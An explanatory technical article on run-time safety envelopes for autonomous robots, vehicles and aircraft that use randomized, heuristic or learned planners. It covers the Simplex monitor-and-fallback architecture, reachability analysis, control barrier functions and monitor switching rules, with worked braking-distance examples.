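# Run-time safety envelopes for autonomous systems that use randomized and heuristic algorithms

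## Why does a randomized or heuristic planner need a separate safety monitor?

An autonomous robot, aircraft or vehicle repeatedly senses its surroundings, plans a movement and carries out part of the plan. The component that proposes the movement is the planner. A randomized planner relies on random samples, so two runs from the same state may give different plans. A heuristic planner follows rules or estimates that usually work but come without a proof that each output is safe. Engineers use both because exact methods are often too slow for a real vehicle in cluttered surroundings, but nobody can verify every output of these planners in advance. Runtime assurance is a design approach that addresses this problem by adding two simpler components. A monitor checks whether each proposal may go ahead while the system runs, and a fallback controller takes over when the monitor blocks one. The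 safety envelope is the set of states in which the monitor lets the planner act freely.

*Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020) describes the planning and control loop commonly used in mobile robots. A high-level planner finds a coarse route on a map, a trajectory planner turns the route into motion around nearby obstacles, and a tracking controller turns that motion into motor torques. Because the sensors see only a limited distance, the robot executes a short plan while it computes the next one. One of the paper's test robots, a Segway moving at up to 1.25 metres per second, replans every half second, so it can travel about 60 centimetres before the next plan has to be ready.

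### How four kinds of planner choose an action

The rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) algorithm builds a tree of possible motions from the robot's current state. *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* (Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for a robot with real dynamics. The algorithm draws a random state and finds the nearest state in the tree. From there, it simulates applying a random control input for a random duration. If the simulated motion hits no obstacle, the algorithm adds the resulting state to the tree. After enough repetitions some branch reaches the goal, and the path from the root to the goal is the plan.

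Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) works on whole sequences of control inputs. In the standard version that Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, analyse, the controller draws M random sequences, simulates each one, and adds up its cost J. Sequence number m then gets the weight

w_m = exp(−J_m/λ) / Σ_j exp(−J_j/λ),

and the plan is the weighted average of all the sequences. The parameter λ, the temperature, sets how sharply the weights favour cheap sequences; as it approaches zero, the cheapest sample takes nearly all the weight. The robot executes only the first input and then repeats the process, starting from the unused remainder of the old plan. As *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) points out, the controller cannot wait for the trajectory to converge before it acts.

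Heuristic search explores a graph of possible states. The standard algorithm, A*, repeatedly expands the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of reaching that state and h estimates the remaining cost to the goal. If h never overestimates, the first path A* returns has the lowest cost in the graph. A vehicle with a deadline often doesn't have time for that search, so designers multiply h by a factor w greater than one. This steers the search towards the goal and yields a path whose cost is at most w times the lowest. "Anytime" versions start with a large w, lower it while time remains, and return the best path found when time runs out.

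A stochastic learned policy chooses commands without searching. A neural network takes in the sensor readings and outputs a probability distribution over commands, such as a mean and a standard deviation for the steering angle, and the system draws one command from it. If the distribution is normal and steering becomes dangerous beyond four standard deviations to one side of the mean, each draw has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. At 20 commands a second, that is roughly two dangerous commands an hour. Always using the mean removes this problem, but someone still has to show that the mean is safe.

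### What the theorems cover

The theory of sampling-based planning mostly concerns two properties. A planner is probabilistically complete if the probability that it finds a solution, where one exists, approaches one as the number of samples grows without limit. It is asymptotically optimal if the cost of its solution also approaches the lowest possible cost. RRT has only the first, weaker property, as Kleinbort and colleagues note, while its variant RRT* has both.

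For RRT in the geometric case, where the robot can move in straight lines, Kleinbort and colleagues prove that the probability of having found no path after k iterations is at most ae^(−bk), for positive constants a and b. How much this guarantees in finite time depends on the constants, which come from the proof. The proof assumes that a path of length L exists with some clearance from the obstacles. It places a chain of balls of radius ν/5 along this path, spaced ν/5 apart, where ν is the smallest of the clearance, the size of the goal region and the tree's step length. Once the tree has reached one ball, a random sample that falls in the next ball extends the tree there. The probability p of such a sample is the volume of the ball, and the tree reaches the goal after m = 5L/ν of these successes.

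If L = 1 and ν = 0.1 in a two-dimensional space with sides of length one, p is about 0.0013, and the 50 successes take about 40,000 samples on average. In six dimensions, which is typical for a robot arm, p falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the 50 successes take about 150 billion samples. Real searches finish far sooner because the proof counts only one narrow way of succeeding. But a designer cannot derive a useful deadline from the theorem, and does not know the clearance in an unfamiliar environment.

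In *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011), the paper that introduced RRT*, Karaman and Frazzoli show that no sampling-based planner can solve a nontrivial problem optimally in finitely many iterations. It is more awkward when the planner returns nothing, because the user cannot tell whether no path exists or the algorithm failed to find one, as Panasoff and Solovey observe in *Effective Sampling for Robot Motion Planning Through the Lens of Lattices* (2025).

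Finite-time results exist, mostly for roadmap planners, which connect samples into a reusable graph. Dobson, Moustakides and Bekris (2014), in *Sampling-based Roadmap Planners are Probably Near-Optimal after Finite Computation*, bound the probability that the path length is close to the optimum. Shaw, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP*, bound the number of samples that suffices to find a path with high probability, though they say much work remains to tighten the bound. Panasoff and Solovey get a stronger guarantee by replacing random samples with a regular lattice. Their planner returns a path at most 1 + ε times as long as the shortest path with clearance δ, and if it returns nothing, no path with that clearance exists. The guarantee applies to a robot that can move in any direction among known obstacles, so it does not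 account for the momentum of a car or an aircraft.

These theorems concern finding a path and its length. Whether the path avoids obstacles depends on the algorithm's collision check, which relies on a map and a motion model. Kousik and colleagues write that designers typically linearize the robot's dynamics to make the check run quickly, and pad the obstacles to absorb the error. More padding leaves less free space to drive through, and a more accurate model takes longer to compute.

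The position of MPPI is weaker still, because obstacles enter only through the cost. Lei and colleagues bound the gap between the plan from M samples and the ideal plan from infinitely many. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed chance of error, the gap is at most

4u_max √(mN/(Mδ)) · exp(C²/(2λ²)),

where u_max is the largest input, m the number of inputs per step, N the number of steps and C an upper limit on the cost. For a 20-step plan with two inputs, 99% confidence and a gap of a tenth of u_max, this formula calls for about 17 million samples if C equals λ, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ if C is five times λ. The paper also gives a sharper version that uses the actual variation in cost and may need far fewer. Still, the quantity under control in both versions is distance from an ideal plan. The analysis keeps every input within its permitted range and places no constraint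 on where the robot goes.

Averaging safe control sequences can also produce an unsafe one. Suppose a car can pass a pole equally well on the left or the right. If the sequences that steer left and those that steer right carry equal weight, their average steers straight at the pole. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, acknowledge that MPPI has trouble with several equally good optima, and therefore prove convergence only for problems with a single best solution. Lei and colleagues make the same assumption. This is a serious restriction for driving because symmetric obstacles are common on roads.

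The usual fix is to add a large collision penalty to the cost function. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) states that penalties and biased sampling encourage safe behaviour but do not guarantee it on their own. In the simulations of *BC-MPPI* (2025), a penalty-based controller failed to reach its target in every scenario, and its collisions increased with the number of obstacles. That controller was the baseline for a competing method, and better tuning might have helped it, so the result is better evidence that penalties can fail than of how often they do.

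Learned policies have the least theory behind them. Training typically maximizes expected return, which is an average over many episodes, so a policy can score well and still cause a disaster in rare cases. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) cite some notable work that proves neural network controllers safe, but they judge that the complexity and changing nature of these systems often rule out rigorous guarantees.

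Kousik and colleagues call planning safe if the robot avoids collisions while executing its plan, and persistently feasible if another safe trajectory or a stopping maneuver is always available before the current plan runs out. A planner can be safe in this sense without being persistently feasible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a collision. Completeness and optimality don't ensure that a planner avoids such states, so an envelope needs a formally defined safe region in addition to a list of obstacles.

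### Why testing does not close the gap

A long record of safe driving or flying gives only limited evidence of safety where the theorems offer no guarantee. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/N, or about 3/N. A thousand runs without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most about three per thousand.

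The same rule holds for hours of operation. The standard reliability formula, which the lecture slides in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* also use, gives the chance of no failure in time t as e^(−λt), where λ is here the failure rate. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t. A developer therefore needs about three million failure-free hours to claim, with 95% confidence, less than one failure per million hours. Running day and night, one vehicle would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, and a hundred vehicles would take nearly three and a half years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Commercial aviation is far stricter. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures, or about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence would take about three billion failure-free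 hours, which is more than three centuries of nonstop flight for a thousand aircraft.

These figures also assume that the test conditions match those of later use and that the runs are independent. Repeating one scenario many times with fresh random samples measures the planner's failure rate only in that scenario. Fixing the random seed makes a test repeatable, but a slightly different starting state can still produce a very different tree. Simulation makes it easier to accumulate test hours, but the claim then depends on the simulator. The evidence also applies only to the version tested. If the developer retrains the policy or changes the cost function, the count of hours may have to start again from zero.

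Exhaustive verification would avoid the need for statistics, but de Niza, Andersson and Moreno note in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that it does not scale to real systems. They propose verifying small components that check the large component's output.

### Planner, monitor and fallback: the Simplex architecture

This arrangement originated in industrial control, where the concern was faulty upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had shown on a pilot plant that a minor change would improve yield and quality. The line manager refused the change because the last attempt to edit the control code had shut down the whole process. Running three computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If one computer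 gets the upgrade, the other two outvote it, and if two get a faulty upgrade, the system fails.

Their alternative was Simplex, which lets a new controller run the plant under the supervision of trusted software. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless the controller keeps correcting it, and invited audience members to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. By their account, the audience could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) examined the control issues and applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

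Lui Sha generalized the idea in a 2001 article under the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting routine but not a fast one. They let the fast routine rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow routine sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast routine does.

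A control command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha instead checks whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still handle. If it would, the command may run, even if it is a poor one. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize.

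This suits a randomized planner well, because the argument does not depend on how the planner produced its proposal. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the planner. The unverified component can even be human. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

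### Which parts must be trusted

In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, the decision module (here the monitor) and the baseline controller (the fallback) need certification in advance, but the advanced controller (the planner) does not. But the trusted part of the system is larger than those two programs. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, that the simple software runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers assumed. The first requirement also covers the operating system and any memory or processor that the components share. A planner that never finishes its search must not be able to take computing time that the monitor needs.

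The monitor can also miss its deadline. De Niza and colleagues built a small drone with a virtual fence and checked its movement commands with a general-purpose logic solver, but they could not guarantee the solver's worst-case running time. If a check was still running just before the deadline, a second verified component ordered the drone to hover, which kept it inside the fence.

The monitor also relies on an estimate of the current state and a model of how the vehicle moves to judge each proposal. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model. They also advise against treating runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the planner itself. If the planner keeps proposing unsafe actions, the vehicle stays under the control of its fallback controller, which may do little more than brake or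 hover.

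## What is a verified safe region, and how is it computed?

The monitor checks whether the vehicle is in a safe region, which is a set of states from which the fallback controller could still bring it to safety. Each state includes the vehicle's position, speed and heading, and anything else that affects its motion. The extent of the region also depends on how much force the brakes or engines can produce.

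### States that have not failed and states that can still avoid failure

Hobbs and colleagues start from the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. This set includes some states that the safe set must exclude, such as their example of a speeding car two feet from a wall.

A set is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once inside, stays inside for as long as that controller runs. A set is control invariant if at least one admissible controller, meaning one that respects the limits of the brakes, motors or control surfaces, makes it forward invariant. The viability kernel is the largest control invariant set within the constraint set, so no safe envelope can be larger.

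For a car driving straight at a wall, a short calculation gives the viability kernel. The car's distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b = 5 m/s². Under full braking it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. The car can stop in time if the margin

h = d − v²/(2b)

is zero or more. At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres. If the gap is only 8 metres, the car has not touched anything yet, but h is −2, and even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall at √(100 − 80), or about 4.5 m/s.

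No better controller could save it. If a is the car's acceleration, which is negative under braking, then d falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate a, so

dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b).

Because the car's acceleration a cannot go below −b, h cannot rise while the car moves forward. Full braking holds h constant, and gentler braking lets it fall. A car with h = −2 therefore cannot get back to zero, while a car with h ≥ 0 can keep h from going negative by braking fully. The set h ≥ 0 is the viability kernel for this problem. It is forward invariant under full braking but not under cruise control. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve for a spacecraft with limited thrust.

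Nagumo's theorem generalizes this reasoning. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if the controller never lets h decrease at a state where h = 0. An engineer can check the boundary instead of simulating every trajectory. The boundary is a curve for the car, but it is an eleven-dimensional surface for a drone with twelve state variables, and the condition has to hold at every point on it.

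### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Most vehicles have no convenient formula like the one for the car. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the region numerically. It starts from a function ℓ(x), usually the signed distance to the failure set, which is positive outside that set and negative inside it. With u for the control and w for the disturbance, the method computes the value function

V(x, t) = max_u min_w min_{t ≤ τ ≤ T} ℓ(x(τ)).

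V(x, t) measures the closest the vehicle comes to failure between time t and time T, starting from state x, under optimal control and the worst-case disturbance. The states where V(x, 0) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure by time T. All other states are safe until then.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game between two players. In its air traffic example, failure means that two aircraft come within five miles of each other horizontally. One aircraft is the controller, and the other is the disturbance, which may react instantly to whatever the controller does. A gust of wind does not react, but treating it as if it did makes the guarantee cover the worst gust that could occur.

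The program works backwards in time. At the final time, V equals ℓ. At each earlier step the program finds the control that raises V fastest against the disturbance that lowers it fastest, and updates V accordingly. It also keeps V from exceeding ℓ, because the closest approach cannot be farther away than the vehicle's present position. In symbols, with f for the vehicle's dynamics, V solves

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

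The control that achieves the maximum is also a ready-made fallback controller. For the car it is full braking.

If ℓ is the distance to the wall and the time horizon is long enough, V equals the margin h derived above. A shorter horizon can label an unsafe state safe. In one second, a car that starts at 10 m/s under full braking covers 7.5 metres, so with a one-second horizon V is positive for a gap of 8 metres. But at the end of that second the car is half a metre from the wall and still moving at 5 m/s. The program therefore has to run until V stops changing. As *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes, the states outside the infinite-horizon tube form the largest safe control invariant set.

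The theory needs few assumptions. Bansal and colleagues assume that the dynamics are bounded and continuous, that the motion can differ only by a limited amount between neighbouring states, and that the sets of controls and disturbances are closed and bounded. The equations of motion can be nonlinear, and the region can have any shape.

This method becomes impractical as state variables are added, because the program stores V on a grid and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points. A system with six variables needs 10¹², which takes eight terabytes for a single copy of V, and one with twelve needs 10²⁴. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. Computers have improved since then, but *Estimation-Aware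 Reachability* (2026) still gives this exponential growth as the reason the classical method works only for low-dimensional systems.

Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, speed up the computation for some systems by splitting the dynamics into smaller subsystems that may share states and controls. If a ten-variable model splits into two four-variable parts and one two-variable part, the grid shrinks from 10²⁰ points to about 2 × 10⁸. They report computations orders of magnitude faster with no additional approximation error, although the result can be slightly conservative when there are disturbances. Bansal and colleagues show results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. When the equations do not split, engineers can treat some states as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but makes the region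 smaller.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a safe set by limiting how fast the system may approach its boundary. Suppose that the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and that h is non-negative inside the set and negative outside. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, some admissible command u satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

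where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) The left side is the rate of change of h. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. If every command obeys the inequality, h stays above h(0)e^(−αt) and so never becomes negative. A safety filter can use the same inequality to correct commands.

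For the car, the inequality becomes a ≤ b(αh/v − 1). With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the car may coast but not accelerate at 20 metres from the wall. At 14 metres it must brake by at least 3 m/s², and at 10 metres it must brake fully. Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h ≥ 0, so h is a valid control barrier function.

A designer can easily choose an h that fails the requirement that an admissible command exists. Suppose the designer instead tells the car to stay at least one second from the wall, and sets h = d − v × 1 s. At 20 m/s and 20 metres, this h is zero and must not fall. Its rate of change is −20 − a, so the car would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times what its brakes can do. This car therefore cannot stay in the region, even though the rule looks sensible and defines the region clearly.

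Once h is known, the monitor only has to evaluate a gradient and an inequality, which takes little computation, but finding h can take a great deal. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), systematic methods exist when the control input has no limits, but the problem becomes quite difficult when the input is limited. In general, h must then be found by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and the amount of computation again grows exponentially.

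One way around this is to accept a smaller region. Hobbs and colleagues take a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1, and a controller that pulls it towards the origin like a damped spring. They use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory. Here it is

E = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Along the motion, dE/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive, so the mass cannot leave the ellipse E ≤ 1. The ellipse fits inside the permitted square, so h = 1 − E describes a verified safe set. This set covers about 69% of the square and leaves out some safe states. Inside the ellipse, the controller's command reaches about 1.27 units, so the argument holds only if the actuator is at least that strong. If the dynamics are polynomial, sum-of-squares optimization can search for such functions automatically, though Hobbs and colleagues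 rate the computation required as moderate to high.

### Simulating a backup maneuver

The monitor can also avoid describing the whole region in advance and check only the current state. It simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over now. For this the designer needs a small set that is already known to be invariant, such as a car standing still, an aircraft flying a safe circle or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Let x_b(θ) be the state after the backup controller has run for θ seconds, starting from x. Singletary and colleagues define the implicit safe set as the states where

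h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_b(T)), min_{0 ≤ θ ≤ T} c(x_b(θ)) }

is zero or more. Here c is non-negative when the vehicle obeys the safety rules, and h_b is non-negative inside the small known set.

If h_I(x) ≥ 0, the backup controller keeps the system within the rules for T seconds and then brings it into a set that it never leaves under that controller. The same is true at every later moment of the maneuver, so the implicit set is forward invariant under the backup controller. The proof assumes that the dynamics, the controller and both functions are Lipschitz continuous, so they cannot change arbitrarily fast as the state changes.

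At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, the simulated car stops after two seconds with 2 metres to spare, so the monitor accepts the state. If the simulation covers only one second, the car is still moving at the end, so the monitor rejects the state even though it is safe. This error is less dangerous than that of the one-second Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, which accepted an unsafe gap of 8 metres. The results differ because the simulated maneuver must end in a set already known to be safe.

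The region depends on the choice of backup maneuver, and a poor choice makes it smaller than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues also analyse a model of an aircraft flying at constant speed near a boundary, with a full left turn as its only backup. If the aircraft is flying straight at the boundary, it needs one turning radius of room. If it is flying parallel to the boundary with the boundary on its left, it needs two, because the turn first takes it closer, whereas a right turn would need none. Designers can enlarge the region by adding maneuvers, since a state is safe if any of them works. Hobbs and colleagues mention an automatic aircraft collision-avoidance system that considers nine maneuvers.

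Each check requires one simulation. Going from two state variables to twelve makes the simulation somewhat slower, whereas a grid with 100 points per variable would become 10²⁰ times larger. If an obstacle moves or the model changes, the monitor only has to update the simulation. But the simulation produces a finite list of points, and the car could leave the permitted area between two of them. At 10 m/s, with points 0.1 seconds apart, it moves up to a metre between points. Requiring half a metre of clearance at every point prevents this, because the car is never more than 0.05 seconds, and therefore half a metre, from the nearest point. Prediction errors are harder to remove because they can grow with the length of the maneuver.

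Using h_I as a control barrier function takes more computation, because the gradient depends on how each variable at the end of the maneuver responds to each variable at the start. With twelve variables, that means tracking 144 extra quantities. Singletary and colleagues avoided computing this gradient when they installed an implicit safe set on a modified F-16. The system enforced every limit on g-force, altitude and position in fourteen test scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This shows that the method can run on a full-size jet, but it is weak evidence of reliability, since fourteen independent successes are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 19%.

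### Regions learned or estimated from data

Several groups fit the region to data instead of deriving it. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway using cameras and a neural network. They started it from many positions and headings in a flight simulator and counted a run as a success if the aircraft's distance from the centre line stayed below a threshold. Almost no runs succeeded with a threshold of 30 feet, about half succeeded with 40 feet, and all succeeded with 50 feet. They then used a statistical model to estimate the largest deviation for every starting position and heading, and took its 40-foot contour as the safety envelope. The contour summarizes the simulated runs well, but it does not prove that every start inside it would succeed.

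Neural networks make it riskier to infer from tested cases that the untested cases between them are safe. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, points out that similar inputs can lead to vastly different outputs. Sharifi therefore treats the boundary of the safe region as probabilistic and looks for it with an evolutionary search in simulation.

Other researchers train a neural network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, penalize the network for violating the equation at states and times sampled by simulating trajectories. To test a network, they drew a million starting states and compared those it labelled safe with those from which its own controller avoided failure. The score is the number of states in both groups divided by the number in at least one.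 It was 0.95 for a quadrotor with 13 state variables and 0.99 for a benchmark with 40, which is more than any grid could handle. Training for that benchmark took 51 minutes. However, the score was only 0.74 for a small race car with seven variables, where a more complicated method reached 0.96, so the number of variables is a poor guide to how well a network will do.

A score of 0.95 means that the label is wrong for about 5% of the states in the two groups combined. Some of these errors only shrink the safe region, but others label a dangerous state as safe. In problems with a disturbance, Park and Tu also tested against the disturbance the network predicted to be worst, but a harsher one may exist. Developers can raise the threshold for a "safe" label until the rate of dangerous errors on test samples falls to, say, one in a thousand. This helps, but it only gives a statistical guarantee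 for states drawn in the same way as the samples. A vehicle that often drives close to the boundary may encounter these errors far more often.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) report a much worse result for a learned control barrier function in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. They simulated a simple wheeled robot following a path from a neural network, with the learned function overriding commands that appeared unsafe. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They explain that methods of this kind typically enforce the barrier condition only at sampled states, so it is not guaranteed to hold between them. The result shows that a function trained as a barrier function can still provide very little protection, but not how often learned barriers fail in general, because this one was a baseline for their own method and they tested it in a single scenario.

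### What "verified" requires

A learned function that fits well is accurate at most of the states where someone checked it, but a verified region must contain no failure states, and the invariance condition must hold at every state on its boundary, using a command that the actuators can deliver. If a learned function overestimates the car's margin by half a metre, it labels a gap of 9.5 metres as safe at 10 m/s, and the car hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. An underestimate of the same size would only make the car brake a little early. A designer can restore the guarantee by subtracting half a metre from the learned margin, but only with a proof that the error never exceeds half a metre, because an average error of half a metre allows larger errors at some states.

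Samples can form part of a proof if there is a proven limit on how fast the checked quantity changes. Suppose every state variable runs from 0 to 1, the condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at each sample, and the quantity changes by at most 0.1 when every variable moves by up to 0.1. The condition then holds throughout a box 0.2 wide centered on each sample. Covering the full range takes 25 such boxes with two variables and about 244 million with twelve. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables, and smaller margins or faster changes increase it steeply.

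Nath and colleagues use bounds that cover a whole box of starting states and disturbances. The resulting set contains every state the vehicle can reach, and usually some that it cannot. For a planar drone, the set overlapped the obstacle, revealing a danger that random simulation could easily miss. A million random runs found only seven collisions, and 10,000 runs would have had about a 93% chance of finding none. But an overlap alone does not prove that a collision is possible, because it may contain only states the vehicle cannot reach. The method is also slow. Checking a five-second flight of a drone with twelve state variables took 36 minutes, even though the controller had only two hidden layers of eight neurons. For a planner with 756 neurons, the bounds grew without limit while the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

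Numerical errors also affect the classical methods. A Hamilton-Jacobi solution on a grid is an approximation, and Bansal and colleagues note that a finer grid makes it more accurate. Strictly speaking, the region is verified only if the designer also bounds the remaining error and shrinks the region to account for it.

### What every proof assumes

All of these proofs apply to a model of the system. The car's margin is correct if the car moves in a straight line, responds to the brakes immediately and can always brake at 5 m/s². If worn tyres reduce this to 4 m/s², the formula still gives a margin of zero for a car travelling at 10 m/s with a 10-metre gap, but the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking.

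Designers usually include the uncertainty in the model. If a slope or a wet road can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. If its speed measurement can also be wrong by 0.5 m/s and its distance measurement by half a metre, it needs about 14.3 metres. The guarantee then covers every combination of errors within those limits, but the safe region is smaller and the monitor intervenes more often. If the designer allows for a disturbance of 5 m/s², which could cancel the brakes, no moving car is safe at any distance from the wall.

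Someone therefore has to choose the disturbance bound, and the proof cannot establish whether that bound is correct. Nath and colleagues assume the bound is known in advance and mention that engineers can also estimate it from data. The safety guarantee then depends on that estimate, even if the rest of the proof is exact.

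## When should the monitor switch to the fallback controller?

Even with a verified safe region, the designer has to decide when the monitor should act. The monitor checks the state only at intervals, and the vehicle keeps moving between checks, so the fallback controller may start too late if the monitor waits until the vehicle reaches the boundary. Switching too early causes a nuisance intervention, which takes control from a planner that was operating safely, wastes time, and can end a mission.

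A common shortcut is to simulate the planner for a short time and switch if the simulation predicts a collision. This has the same flaw as the one-second Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, because the simulation may end before a collision that is already unavoidable. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) points out that simulating further ahead doesn't help in general, because the path to an unavoidable failure can always be longer than the simulation.

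Suppose the braking car can also accelerate, at up to 3 m/s². If the car is travelling at 10 m/s under full acceleration, a monitor that checks for contact with the wall within the next 0.2 seconds switches to the fallback controller at a gap of about 2.1 metres. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s. The monitor therefore has to check whether the car could leave the safe region, which happens well before it touches the wall.

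### The SOTER rule

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots that includes a switching rule with a safety proof. The monitor runs every Δ seconds. While the planner is in control, the monitor computes every state the system could reach in the next 2Δ seconds under any command the planner might give. If any of these states lies outside the safe set, the fallback takes over. The planner regains control only when a later check finds the system in an inner subset of the safe set.

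The proof needs three conditions:

- The monitor runs every Δ seconds, and the planner and the fallback each run at least that often.
- From any state in the safe set, the fallback keeps the system in the safe set forever.
- From any state in the inner set, no command can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ seconds.

Desai and colleagues prove that one of two statements is always true. Either the fallback is in control and the system is in the safe set, or the planner is in control and no command could take the system out of the safe set within the next Δ seconds. SOTER starts with the fallback in control, so a start inside the safe set makes the claim true at the beginning. At each check, one of four things happens:

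1. The fallback stays in control. By the second condition, the system stays in the safe set.
2. The fallback returns control to the planner. The system is in the inner set, so it is safe for 2Δ seconds whatever the planner does. The next check comes after Δ seconds, so at least Δ seconds of safety remain until then.
3. The planner stays in control. The monitor has just confirmed 2Δ seconds of safety, so again at least Δ seconds remain until the next check.
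4. The planner loses control. The previous check, Δ seconds ago, guaranteed 2Δ seconds of safety, so Δ seconds are left. The fallback runs at least once in that time, while the system is still in the safe set, and keeps it there from then on.

The monitor looks two periods ahead because of the last case. If it looked only one period ahead, the system could reach the boundary just as the next check began, leaving the fallback no time to act.

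Engineers need to know nothing about the planner except the range of commands it can give. But the monitor must assume the planner will give the worst command in that range, even if it is about to brake.

### What slow monitoring costs

For the car, the worst command is full acceleration. The margin h, the gap left over after full braking, then falls at 1.6 times the speed. Over T seconds it falls by

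1.6 (vT + 1.5T²) metres.

The monitor has to switch when h is smaller than this amount, calculated with T = 2Δ. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the amount at 10 m/s is about 3.3 metres. Adding the 10 metres of braking distance gives a switching distance of about 13.3 metres. If the monitor runs every 0.5 seconds, the amount rises to 18.4 metres and the switching distance to about 28.4 metres.

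The car and its brakes are the same in both cases, so the extra 15 metres of road are due entirely to the slower monitor. At 15 metres from an obstacle, the planner can drive at up to 10.7 m/s with the fast monitor, but only up to 5.8 m/s with the slow one. An accurate but slow reachability calculation can therefore restrict the planner more than a rough one that runs more often.

### Giving control back

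*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional Simplex design in which the fallback controller, once it takes over, stays in control permanently. If a drone's fallback can only hover, a single unnecessary switch would end the mission.

Returning control too readily can make it flip back and forth between the planner and the fallback. This can happen with the inner set that Desai and colleagues used in their motion tests, the largest that the third condition allows, because its boundary coincides with the switching boundary. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s just inside the switching distance, and its monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The fallback brakes for one period and slows the car to 9.5 m/s. This lowers the required margin from 3.30 to 3.14 metres, while full braking leaves the actual margin at almost 3.30 metres. The planner gets control back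 at once, accelerates and loses it again.

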